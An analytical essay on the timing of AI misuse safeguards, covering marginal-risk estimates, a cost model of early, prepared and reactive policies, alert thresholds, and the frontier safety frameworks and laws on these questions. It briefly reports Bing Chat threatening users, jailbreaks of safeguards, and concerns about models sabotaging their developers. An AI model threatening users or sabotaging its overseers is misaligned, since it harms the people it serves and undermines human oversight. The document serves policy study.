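A deployer that builds safeguards before seeing any misuse has to guess what the misuse will be. OpenAI guessed wrong with GPT-3, a language model it opened to outside developers in 2020. It had worried most about political disinformation, and it limited how much text the model could produce at once because propagandists had been writing long misleading articles by hand. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that these limits had little effect on rule violations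 in a pilot study. OpenAI came to think that short posts that spread or promote misleading content might be the greater risk. It also stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

From its first day, the length limit would have inconvenienced anyone who wanted a long story or report. An early safeguard burdens lawful users whether or not the danger ever arrives, and the size of that burden depends heavily on how many harmless requests the safeguard blocks.

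Rules made too soon can also be hard to remove. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that governments should begin with transparency laws, partly because "overly prescriptive legislation" could turn into safety theatre. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replies that this is too slow on Amodei's own timeline, in which powerful AI is one or two years away. Both points apply more to laws than to a company's own filters. A company can withdraw a bad filter in an afternoon, though its managers may hesitate if they expect to be blamed for the next misuse.

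Rules can be written to be easier to correct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), requested by the state's governor, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It recommends a way for policymakers to update them as the technology changes, including by replacing the measure itself as well as adjusting the number. OpenAI's length limit needed a different measure, because a different maximum length would have been just as useless.

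### How much does the tool add?

Another argument for waiting is that many AI tools add little to what wrongdoers can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to test this claim for open-weight models. They call the added danger "marginal risk". To estimate it, an analyst works through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
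2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. When they applied the steps themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the risk considerable for fake nudes, because people could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use the result without much skill.

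When to introduce safeguards depends partly on how much a tool adds to a criminal's abilities. If it adds almost nothing, its safeguards prevent almost nothing, and lawful users still have to put up with them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further. In a passage quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), he argues that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks".

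Estimates of marginal risk go out of date. The low 2024 estimate for finding security flaws rested on a stated assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. By late 2026, OpenAI's best models were breaking into the hardest simulated network that the AI Security Institute had built. This doesn't prove that attackers have gained more than defenders, but the estimate needs to be redone before anyone relies on it.

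A lack of studies also doesn't show that a risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues make this point when they note that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The method is good for estimating how much harm a safeguard could prevent, but it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to delay one.

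### Learning by releasing in stages

If real misuse is hard to predict, a deployer might learn more by releasing a model carefully and watching what people do with it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the reasoning behind this approach. The company used to expect AI to become powerful in one sudden jump, so it thought the only way to practise for that was to treat weak systems with "outsized caution", as it did in 2019 when it held back GPT-2, an early text generator. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the best way to prepare for the next one is to learn from how people use the current one.

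Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this account of GPT-2. According to The Decoder, he replied that OpenAI released the model gradually, so it was already learning in stages. If he is right, caution and learning are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about how fast to release models.

Fisher and Hanemann had considered the same problem in 1985. Arrow and Fisher's argument for holding back assumes that information arrives whether or not the owner develops the land. If developing is the only way to learn, the case for some development gets stronger. For example, an oil company may have to drill a test well to find out whether there is oil. But Fisher and Hanemann thought such cases were less common than they seemed, since scientists can usually study an environmental harm without causing it. They also noted that the right amount of development depends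 on how soon further development stops providing new information, which may happen after a single test well.

Testers can measure much of what an AI model can do without releasing it to the public, but they can't easily find out what a million people will try to do with it. OpenAI learned this from the videos of Martin Luther King that people made with Sora 2. It might have learned much the same from a release to a few hundred users, who would have made far fewer such videos.

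Learning from release also works less well when the harm is hidden, or when capability rises too fast for the lessons to carry over. Other companies can also learn only from what the first one publishes. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating a period without accidents as evidence of safety, since the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded.

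They respond to a shortage of evidence by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to assess risks, report incidents and register large models. Limited evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing information at a fairly low cost. They answer the objection that this information would lead to heavier regulation by saying it would do so only by persuading people.

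They were writing about governments, but a deployer can make the same distinction. Recording misuse attempts and repeating capability tests hardly affect ordinary users, and both make it easier to decide later whether a filter's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. OpenAI defends gradual deployment as a way to learn from release, but in the same statement it puts the best time to act "before risks fully materialize".

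### A model of the three policies

A small model shows how these considerations trade off. It covers the 12 months after launch. With probability *p*, the system becomes dangerous at month 6 and stays dangerous. Otherwise it never does. The costs can be in any unit, such as millions of dollars:

- Building the safeguards costs *b* = 10.
- Running them costs *c* = 1 a month, including the burden on lawful users.
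- A dangerous system without safeguards does harm worth *h* = 20 a month.

The deployer takes one month to notice that the system has become dangerous. It then needs three months to put safeguards in place if it has nothing ready, or 0.25 months (about a week) if it has prepared them.

The early deployer builds the safeguards and runs them all year. It pays *b* + 12*c*, or 22, whatever happens.

The prepared deployer builds the safeguards whether or not the danger arrives, at a cost of 10. If the danger arrives, the system is unprotected for 1.25 months and the safeguards run for the remaining 4.75. The expected cost is *b* + *p*(1.25*h* + 4.75*c*), or 10 + 29.75*p*.

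The reactive deployer has no costs unless the danger arrives. If it does, the system is unprotected for four months and the safeguards run for the last two. The expected cost is *p*(*b* + 4*h* + 2*c*), or 92*p*.

| Policy | If danger never arrives | If danger arrives | Expected, *p* = 0.1 | Expected, *p* = 0.3 | Expected, *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Prepared | 10 | 39.75 | 13.0 | 18.9 | 24.9 |
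| Reactive | 0 | 92 | 9.2 | 27.6 | 46 |

The reactive policy costs least when *p* is 0.1, the prepared policy when it is 0.3, and the early policy when it is 0.5. The reactive and prepared policies cost the same when 92*p* = 10 + 29.75*p*, so *p* is about 0.16. The prepared and early policies cost the same when *p* is about 0.4.

These numbers are only illustrative, and a deployer with different costs would get different crossing points. The model also assumes that safeguards stop all the harm once they are running.

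### Changing one assumption at a time

The table below shows how the crossing points move when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Reactive is cheapest if *p* is | Prepared is cheapest if *p* is | Early is cheapest if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 16% | 16–40% | above 40% |
| Harm is ten times as severe | below 1.8% | 1.8–4.7% | above 4.7% |
| Harm is a quarter as severe | below 48% | above 48% | never |
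| Harm doubles every month | below 3.6% | 3.6–35% | above 35% |
| Detection takes three months | below 16% | 16–18% | above 18% |
| Safeguards let 27% of the harm through | below 21% | 21–52% | above 52% |
| One harmless year in five has a false alarm | below 14% | 14–38% | above 38% |

**Severity** affects the results most. If the harm is ten times as bad, the early policy has the lowest cost even at a 5% chance of danger, but if the harm is a quarter as bad, it never does. The lower severity would apply, by the marginal-risk argument, if criminals could do three-quarters of the damage with other tools. The deployer should then count only the remaining quarter, 5 a month, as harm its safeguards could prevent.

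The basic model also has the same harm every month, which is unrealistic for abuse that spreads. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that when a risk spreads exponentially, delay can cost orders of magnitude more than early action. If the harm is 20 in the first month and doubles each month, four unprotected months cause 300 in harm instead of 80. Under the prepared policy, harm over the 1.25 unprotected months rises only from 25 to 30. At *p* = 0.1, the reactive policy goes from the lowest total cost of the three to the highest, at 31.2. Abuse can grow even faster, as the surge in Grok images showed.

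**Detection delay** mainly affects the choice between the early and prepared policies. When detection takes three months, the prepared policy is best only in a very narrow range, because a deployer with everything ready but poor tests turns its safeguard on too late. With immediate detection, the prepared policy would cost at most 20.75 and would beat the early policy at every value of *p*. Its crossing point with the reactive policy stays at 16% because the model gives both deployers the same delay. This assumption favors the reactive deployer, who may detect the danger later if it waits for victims to complain.

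Safeguards usually let some harm through. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, multiplies the chances that a deployer detects a failure, responds in time and contains it. If each of these is 90%, the safeguards stop about 73% of the harm. At *p* = 0.5, the prepared policy then costs slightly less than the early policy (37.7 against 38.3), because the early deployer still pays the same amount each month but gets less protection.

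The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards catch harmful and harmless failures equally well. *R-BED* notes that if they mostly catch the harmless ones, the formula understates the remaining harm. This could easily happen with misuse, because a filter may stop nine out of ten attempts by curious teenagers but miss the one professional criminal who would have done most of the damage.

Leakiness can also account for what a reactive deployer learns. Safeguards built before any misuse can miss misuse the deployer did not expect, as OpenAI's length limits did. Suppose such safeguards let 27% of the harm through, while those built afterwards let none through. At *p* = 0.3, the early policy costs 31.8, the prepared policy 26.6 and the reactive policy 27.6, so what the reactive deployer learns nearly makes up for three months without protection.

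A missed trigger is far worse than a false one. If a test wrongly signals danger in month 7, the prepared deployer runs unnecessary safeguards for 4.75 months, at a cost of 4.75. The reactive deployer loses 12 because it also has to build the safeguards. If the prepared deployer's tests miss one danger in five, and the resulting harm continues to the end of the year, the deployer's expected cost at *p* = 0.3 rises from 18.9 to 24.3, which is more than the early policy costs.

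### Where expected cost is a poor guide

Expected cost works well for harms that happen often. A company that deals with thousands of small frauds a year will see losses close to the average, and it can correct its estimate of *p* from experience, which it can't do for a pandemic.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100,000 on the model's scale, and an early policy costing 22 would prevent it. The policy is worth adopting if the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand, which makes the expected loss 100, but not if the chance is one in a hundred thousand, which makes the expected loss 1. Nobody has data that could distinguish these two probabilities for an event that has never happened, so the deployer's answer depends on a guess, and a more precise calculation won't help. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) made the same point about climate change. Doctors can learn the frequency of a disease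 from health records, but the climate changes only once, so its probabilities are in a statistical sense unknowable.

For such cases, Sunstein recommends special precautions against the worst outcome. In the model, someone who looked only at the worst outcome would compare 22, 39.75 and 92, and choose the early policy however small *p* was. Taken literally, this rule would require safeguards against every imaginable disaster, including some that no real system could help to cause. A deployer therefore needs some evidence that the danger is possible, even if it can't estimate the probability.

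The risk of catastrophe also weakens the case for the prepared policy. The model spreads harm evenly over the months, so a gap of 1.25 months adds only 25 to the total harm. But a single harmful event, such as one person obtaining working instructions for a weapon, could happen entirely within the gap. For this kind of harm, safeguards that come on a week after the deployer notices the danger may be no better than none, and the prepared policy makes sense only if its trigger is met well before the system becomes dangerous.

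### Who pays and who benefits

The model adds up everyone's costs, but the deployer, who chooses the policy, bears only some of them. Lawful users bear much of the running cost, and the victims of misuse bear most of the harm. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that what is good for a user may be bad for society.

Suppose the deployer bears all the other costs but only a tenth of the harm, through lost customers and damage to its reputation. Its own *h* is then 2 instead of 20. At *p* = 0.5, the early policy costs the deployer 22, the prepared policy 13.6 and the reactive policy 10. The deployer would save money by waiting, although the reactive policy costs society as a whole 46, more than twice as much as the early one. The reactive policy remains the cheapest for the deployer until *p* reaches 0.78. Fines and lawsuits can reduce the gap between the deployer's costs and society's by making the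 deployer pay for more of the harm.

A deployer can also be too cautious for selfish reasons. One widely reported crime may hurt it more than refusing thousands of researchers, most of whom will give up without complaining. In that case, a deployer that weighs only its own interests will overstate the benefit of safeguards and leave out much of the harm they do.

An estimate of total harm can be correct and still leave out how unfairly the harm is distributed. An identity check that wastes a minute for each of a million people might do as much total harm as the abuse it prevents, but the lost minute is trivial to each of them, while the abuse may ruin someone's life. The estimate may also omit the people most at risk, because harm that nobody has measured counts as zero. Casper and colleagues point out that AI researchers come mostly from a few countries and tend to overlook problems elsewhere,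 such as those linked to caste and religion in India.

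## Choosing a safety margin and a trigger

A prepared policy works against catastrophic misuse only if it is triggered well before the model becomes dangerous. The deployer therefore has to decide how large a safety margin to leave and what evidence should trigger the policy.

AI companies have written rules on safety margins and triggers since 2023, when Anthropic published the first framework of this kind. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

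### Ways to measure the margin

A margin can be a multiple of **training compute**. For example, a developer might set its trigger at the point where a model would still need six times as much compute to become dangerous. Developers usually count "effective compute", which includes better methods as well as more hardware. If a company triples its hardware and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Developers can schedule tests in advance with this margin because they know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts.

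The weakness is that a model can improve with hardly any more training. One enhancement of the kind Davidson and colleagues measured, equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute, could use up nearly all of a sixfold margin.

A margin in **time** is easier to compare with the work that safeguards require. If a classifier takes four months to build and test, the developer needs at least four months' warning. But the developer can only forecast when a model will become dangerous, and forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong by several months.

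A margin in **test score** is the simplest to check, because anyone with the results can see whether a model scored above 40. But gaining ten points may take a month in the middle of the scale and a year near the top.

The remaining option is to look for **precursor skills**, which a model would need before it could do the dangerous task. Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models, proposed this in 2024. They would break a dangerous capability into components and sort these into zones by how close each is to the final danger. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about a precursor as soon as they found it in their own tests, before releasing the model. The proposal is mainly about sharing information, but a deployer could use the same zones to decide when to prepare safeguards.

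In cybersecurity, for example, an intruder has to find a flaw, exploit it, move through the network and avoid detection. Irregular found GPT-6 Astra much worse at avoiding detection than at exploiting flaws, which would put it close to the final zone with one skill still weak. A single average score would not show this. The method depends on listing the right skills, though. A model might never learn to avoid detection and still do great damage by working faster than defenders can respond.

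### Calculating an alert level

An alert level is the test score at which the deployer should start to act. It has to be low enough that a model just below it cannot become dangerous before the deployer has tested again and put safeguards in place. The calculation is short:

*A* = *D* − *g*(*R* + *L*) − *e*

*D* is the score at which the model becomes dangerous, *g* is the expected growth in points per month, *R* is the number of months between reviews, *L* is the time from the start of a review until safeguards are running, and *e* is the number of points testers probably miss through weak elicitation.

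Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a capability score of 60 out of 100 and gains three points a month. The deployer reviews it every six months, needs one month to test it and decide, and needs another month to switch on safeguards it has already built. Its testers usually underestimate the score by about four points. The alert level is 60 − 3 × (6 + 2) − 4, or 32.

The worst case is a model that scores just below the alert level. If it scores 31 on 1 January, its real ability is about 35. By the next review on 1 July, its ability has reached 53. The tests finish on 1 August, when it is at 56, and the safeguards are running on 1 September, when it is at 59, which leaves the deployer one point to spare.

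| Assumption changed | Alert level |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| Reviews every three months | 41 |
| Growth of five points a month | 16 |
| Growth of five points a month and reviews every three months | 31 |
| Safeguards not yet built, which adds four months | 20 |
| Testers miss ten points instead of four | 26 |

More frequent reviews almost make up for faster growth here, which helps because a deployer controls how often it tests but not how fast its users' software improves. Building safeguards in advance also lets the deployer set a higher alert threshold, so fewer harmless models trigger an alert.

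If growth is as slow as one point a month, a model that reaches the alert level of 32 will take another two years to become dangerous. If the deployer switched on every safeguard at the alert, users would face unnecessary restrictions for those two years. It would be better to use the alert to start less burdensome measures, such as monthly tests and finishing the classifier, and to restrict users at a second, higher level.

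The same method works for time horizons, except that growth multiplies the horizon. If a model becomes dangerous at an eight-hour horizon and the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 3.3-fold in the eight months from one review until safeguards are running, so the alert level is about 2.5 hours. Allowing for the 2.3-fold measurement error that ErnestScribbler found possible lowers it to about one hour, and much of the margin would then protect against that error.

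### Shown, not ruled out, or forecast

A deployer can act when tests show that a model is dangerous, when the deployer cannot rule out danger, or when the deployer expects danger before the next review. These triggers can occur many months apart.

Suppose the test above can be wrong by eight points in either direction, and growth is again three points a month with reviews every six months. The deployer can be sure the model has reached 60 only at a score of 68, and it can no longer rule out 60 once the score reaches 52. Once the score reaches 34, the deployer should expect to be unable to rule out 60 by the next review. This forecast trigger is met six months before the deployer becomes unable to rule out danger, and the deployer can be sure of danger about five months after that.

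**Waiting for proof** causes the fewest unnecessary restrictions, but proof can take too long. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial to measure how much its models helped with biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such trials finish.

**Acting when danger cannot be ruled out** puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI used this trigger for Astra, a model it was still developing. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the response by 25 days.

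Once a model passes the easy tests, though, this trigger may keep the safeguards on until someone designs a better test, because every later model will probably pass them too. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Careless testers who don't draw out a model's full abilities can instead seem to have ruled out a danger that is really there.

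This trigger accounts for uncertainty about what a model can do today, but not for improvement after the test. In the example, a model that scores 51 is safely below the trigger but could pass 60 in three months. **Acting on a forecast** accounts for both, so it is the only one of these triggers that fully suits a model expected to improve. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because a company under pressure to release a model can forecast slower improvement.

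### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, came closest to the calculation above. It required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The tests had to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute below the dangerous level.

Effective compute could grow fourfold between one test and the next, and a model that had passed the first would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic has used as an illustration, the full sixfold buffer would last about ten months and the remaining factor of 1.5 about two. Two months is enough time to switch on finished safeguards but probably not to build new ones.

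The buffer didn't work as planned. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, included in the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but acknowledged that it might need numerical predictions later.

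Some of the tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. That made the buffer less reliable, because Anthropic did not know exactly how capable the model was. One round of tests was three days late, and the company defended the delay by pointing out that the extra time had improved the elicitation.

The second version of the policy, published that month, replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's results. Anthropic kept the fourfold compute interval but lengthened the time interval from three months to six, because testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case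 that a model was far enough from each threshold.

A careful test every six months may be better than a rushed one every three, but a company that tests half as often should start to act earlier. In the worked example, the longer interval lowers the alert level from 41 to 32. Anthropic lengthened its interval and dropped its fixed buffer in the same revision, so it had no number to adjust for the change.

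Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. In May, it narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, its set of safeguards against people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many users getting round the safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. It switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that month.

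### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026, explaining that capability levels set in advance had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. In several cases its models had clearly come near a threshold, but it could not tell whether they had passed it. It had switched on the safeguards anyway, though its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

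The other main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if it paused to build safeguards and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It therefore separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved its strictest security requirements into the second category.

Williams and Freund identify the two changes to Anthropic's policy that matter most for acting early. Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable, and it now specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability, where it used to look two levels ahead. They disliked the new policy at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They point out that the old policy already had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked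 similar safeguards, and that it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, which could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

That last argument applies to any policy with a trigger. The more burdensome a trigger's consequences are for the company, the more tempting it is to interpret the evidence so that the trigger isn't met. Milder consequences reduce the temptation, but also the protection. Giving the decision to someone outside the company would avoid that tradeoff, though Anthropic so far requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

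### What still commits Anthropic to act early

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, contains no compute interval and no numerical buffer. Several of its commitments still bear on later capability:

- **Existing safeguards stay on.** Anthropic commits to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, whatever its competitors do. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, the company will extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of request.
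- **Regular reports.** It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including its plans for monitoring and reducing them. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed.
- **Delay in limited cases.** It will hold back development if it has, or "will imminently develop", a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will also do so if all its competitors have strong safeguards and it has not yet matched them.

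The promise to delay is the strictest of these, and its trigger is a forecast. But it covers only a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, which takes far more capability than helping a criminal does. Anthropic also publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments.

For biological weapons, the policy therefore works largely because strong safeguards are already running. For other misuse, it commits the company to much less. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund note that the rewrite removed the earlier references to cyber operations. The company can do more than the policy requires, as it did when it delayed a model for six weeks to improve its classifiers.

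### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the idea of a buffer. It is based on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Below each level, the company sets an alert threshold meant to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The alert threshold is a forecast trigger, with the same purpose as the score of 32 in the worked example. If progress is so fast that the "safety buffer" is no longer adequate, the company can test more often or adjust the alert thresholds.

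The framework contains no figures for the buffer, the growth rate or the interval between tests, so an outsider can't repeat the calculation. The December 2025 assessment *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer only 25% for an unexplained safety buffer. It scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and the totals ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%.

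Google DeepMind has also changed how it may respond to an alert. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), if a model set off an alert but was still quite far from the critical level, the company might add further assessments. Under the 2026 version, it may respond by updating the alert threshold. This could be sensible if the first threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company raise a threshold that a model has just reached.

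The company also allows itself to wait until a model reaches a critical level before choosing specific safeguards, because it can't always anticipate which will be suitable. Waiting gives up some of the benefit of an early alert. In the worked example, a deployer with four months of building left needed an alert level of 20 instead of 32.

The 2026 version adds "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, distinguishes these levels, which describe less serious harm that calls for safeguards in its own right, from alert thresholds, which give early warning of a critical level. The commentary welcomes the addition but criticises the level for biological and similar weapons, because it differs from the critical level only in saying "significant" harm instead of "severe",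 and the company does not explain the difference.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each kind of danger, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

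In cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The High level is a sort of margin, because a company that already has strong safeguards for High has less to add when a model approaches Critical. The size of that margin depends on how quickly models can move from High to Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol was at High, and Astra, the next major model, reached Critical.

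OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model, which in principle allows for better prompts and agent software. It also includes "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't say how large they are. Its example is treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out. This allows for errors in testing, but it doesn't by itself allow for growth in capability over the following six months.

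| Policy | Margin | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Sixfold effective compute | Tests at every fourfold increase or three months | Stronger safeguards, or a pause |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No number | A judgement that a model has reached a threshold | Keep or extend current safeguards; delay only in limited cases |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A "safety buffer" with no stated size | An alert that a critical level may come before the next assessment | Closer analysis and a response plan |
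| OpenAI | "Appropriate safety margins" with no stated size | A level reached, or impossible to rule out | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |

### What the EU code requires

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires more on this subject than the companies' own frameworks do. Signatories must define risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Otherwise a company could run out of thresholds just as its models became most dangerous.

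The code's safety margin must also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, so a company whose models have repeatedly exceeded its forecasts should leave a larger margin. The code doesn't specify a size, which is understandable because a margin suitable for cyberattacks could be far too small for biological weapons. But this leaves the signatory to choose the most important number.

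Signatories can use ranges or probabilities to forecast when they will reach the next tier. They must give reasons and state their assumptions, so the European Commission's AI Office can later compare the forecast with what happened. Between full assessments, they must run lighter tests at points they set in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training compute.

The code also contains a forecast trigger. If a signatory can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it has to take measures before going ahead, just as it would if they were already unacceptable. A company that followed this strictly could not justify a release on the grounds that the model was just below the threshold on launch day.

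### California and New York

The American state laws are mostly about openness. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how it uses those assessments to choose safeguards. The law covers risks such as a single incident killing more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

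The law addresses later gains by requiring the developer to explain how it decides when changes to a model require new disclosures, and to publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version. These rules cover the developer's own updates much better than improvements in users' software. The developer must also review its framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. The law doesn't require a safety margin or a forecast.

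New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and lets them set the thresholds.

California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for companies that fail to follow their own frameworks. That makes voluntary promises more reliable, but it may also discourage precise ones. If a company promises a sixfold buffer and leaves only a fivefold one, the violation is clear, but it would be very hard to prove that a competitor broke a promise to leave an "appropriate" margin. The EU code reduces this problem by specifying what a margin has to take into account, though it doesn't set the size.

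### Vague and moving thresholds

Some vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody can list every way to misuse a model years in advance. It does the most damage when a company must decide quickly about a finished model. A critic of OpenAI's April 2025 framework argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was not much of a commitment, and that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had a model that might have Critical capabilities.

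Companies also tend to revise thresholds when a model comes near them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold from its rewritten policy and kept one for a much greater ability, doubling the pace of AI progress. It has since revised the remaining threshold twice, most recently in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

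This threshold concerns automated research, not misuse, but the same thing could happen to any threshold. Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, so it had not dropped the subject. But the old policy would have required it to make a case that it had dealt with the risks when it reached the lower threshold, and that requirement disappeared just as it became likely to apply.

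OpenAI's revision looks less convenient for the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had announced that Astra might be at Critical. Yet on 1 September OpenAI still judged Astra by the published definition and rated it Critical.

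A company will sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold, especially if it was written before anyone had seen the capability it describes. The company can make the change easier to trust by finishing its assessment of the current model under the old threshold and publishing the result alongside the new threshold. Readers could then see whether the model would have met the old threshold, and judge whether the company changed it because of something it had learned or because it had become inconvenient.

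## Building safeguards early and switching them on under uncertainty

More than four years before AI companies began writing thresholds, OpenAI had to decide how cautiously to release a model. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator that could continue a user's opening sentence for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse, so it published only a small version with about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters.

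### What the GPT-2 delay achieved

OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though outside researchers had confirmed some of its fears. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to produce propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave the half-size version, which was already public.

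Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of making its work harder for academics to check. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, got round the delay by publishing a copy of about the same size, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Defenders replied that the delay had done little harm and had given researchers time to study the model. OpenAI had admitted from the start that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It delayed the release partly because it was unsure what people could do with GPT-2, and partly to practise for more dangerous models and get researchers to discuss publishing rules before those arrived.

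We can't tell from the lack of observed misuse who was right, because machine-written spam is hard to recognise and anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 could use the smaller versions for most of that year. A clearer weakness of the delay is that it produced almost no protection. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the model it published in November was no harder to misuse than the one it had held back in February.

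### Claude Opus 4

By 2025, companies were using the time before a release to build protections. In February, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it judged far enough below its threshold for biological and similar weapons to need only baseline protections. But the model had improved on some of the tasks that stand in for weapons work, and Anthropic expected its next models to come near the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to protect its next top model more strongly, even if it had not established that the model needed it. It wanted the protections to be ready in time, and it wanted to start early because it expected to have to correct them.

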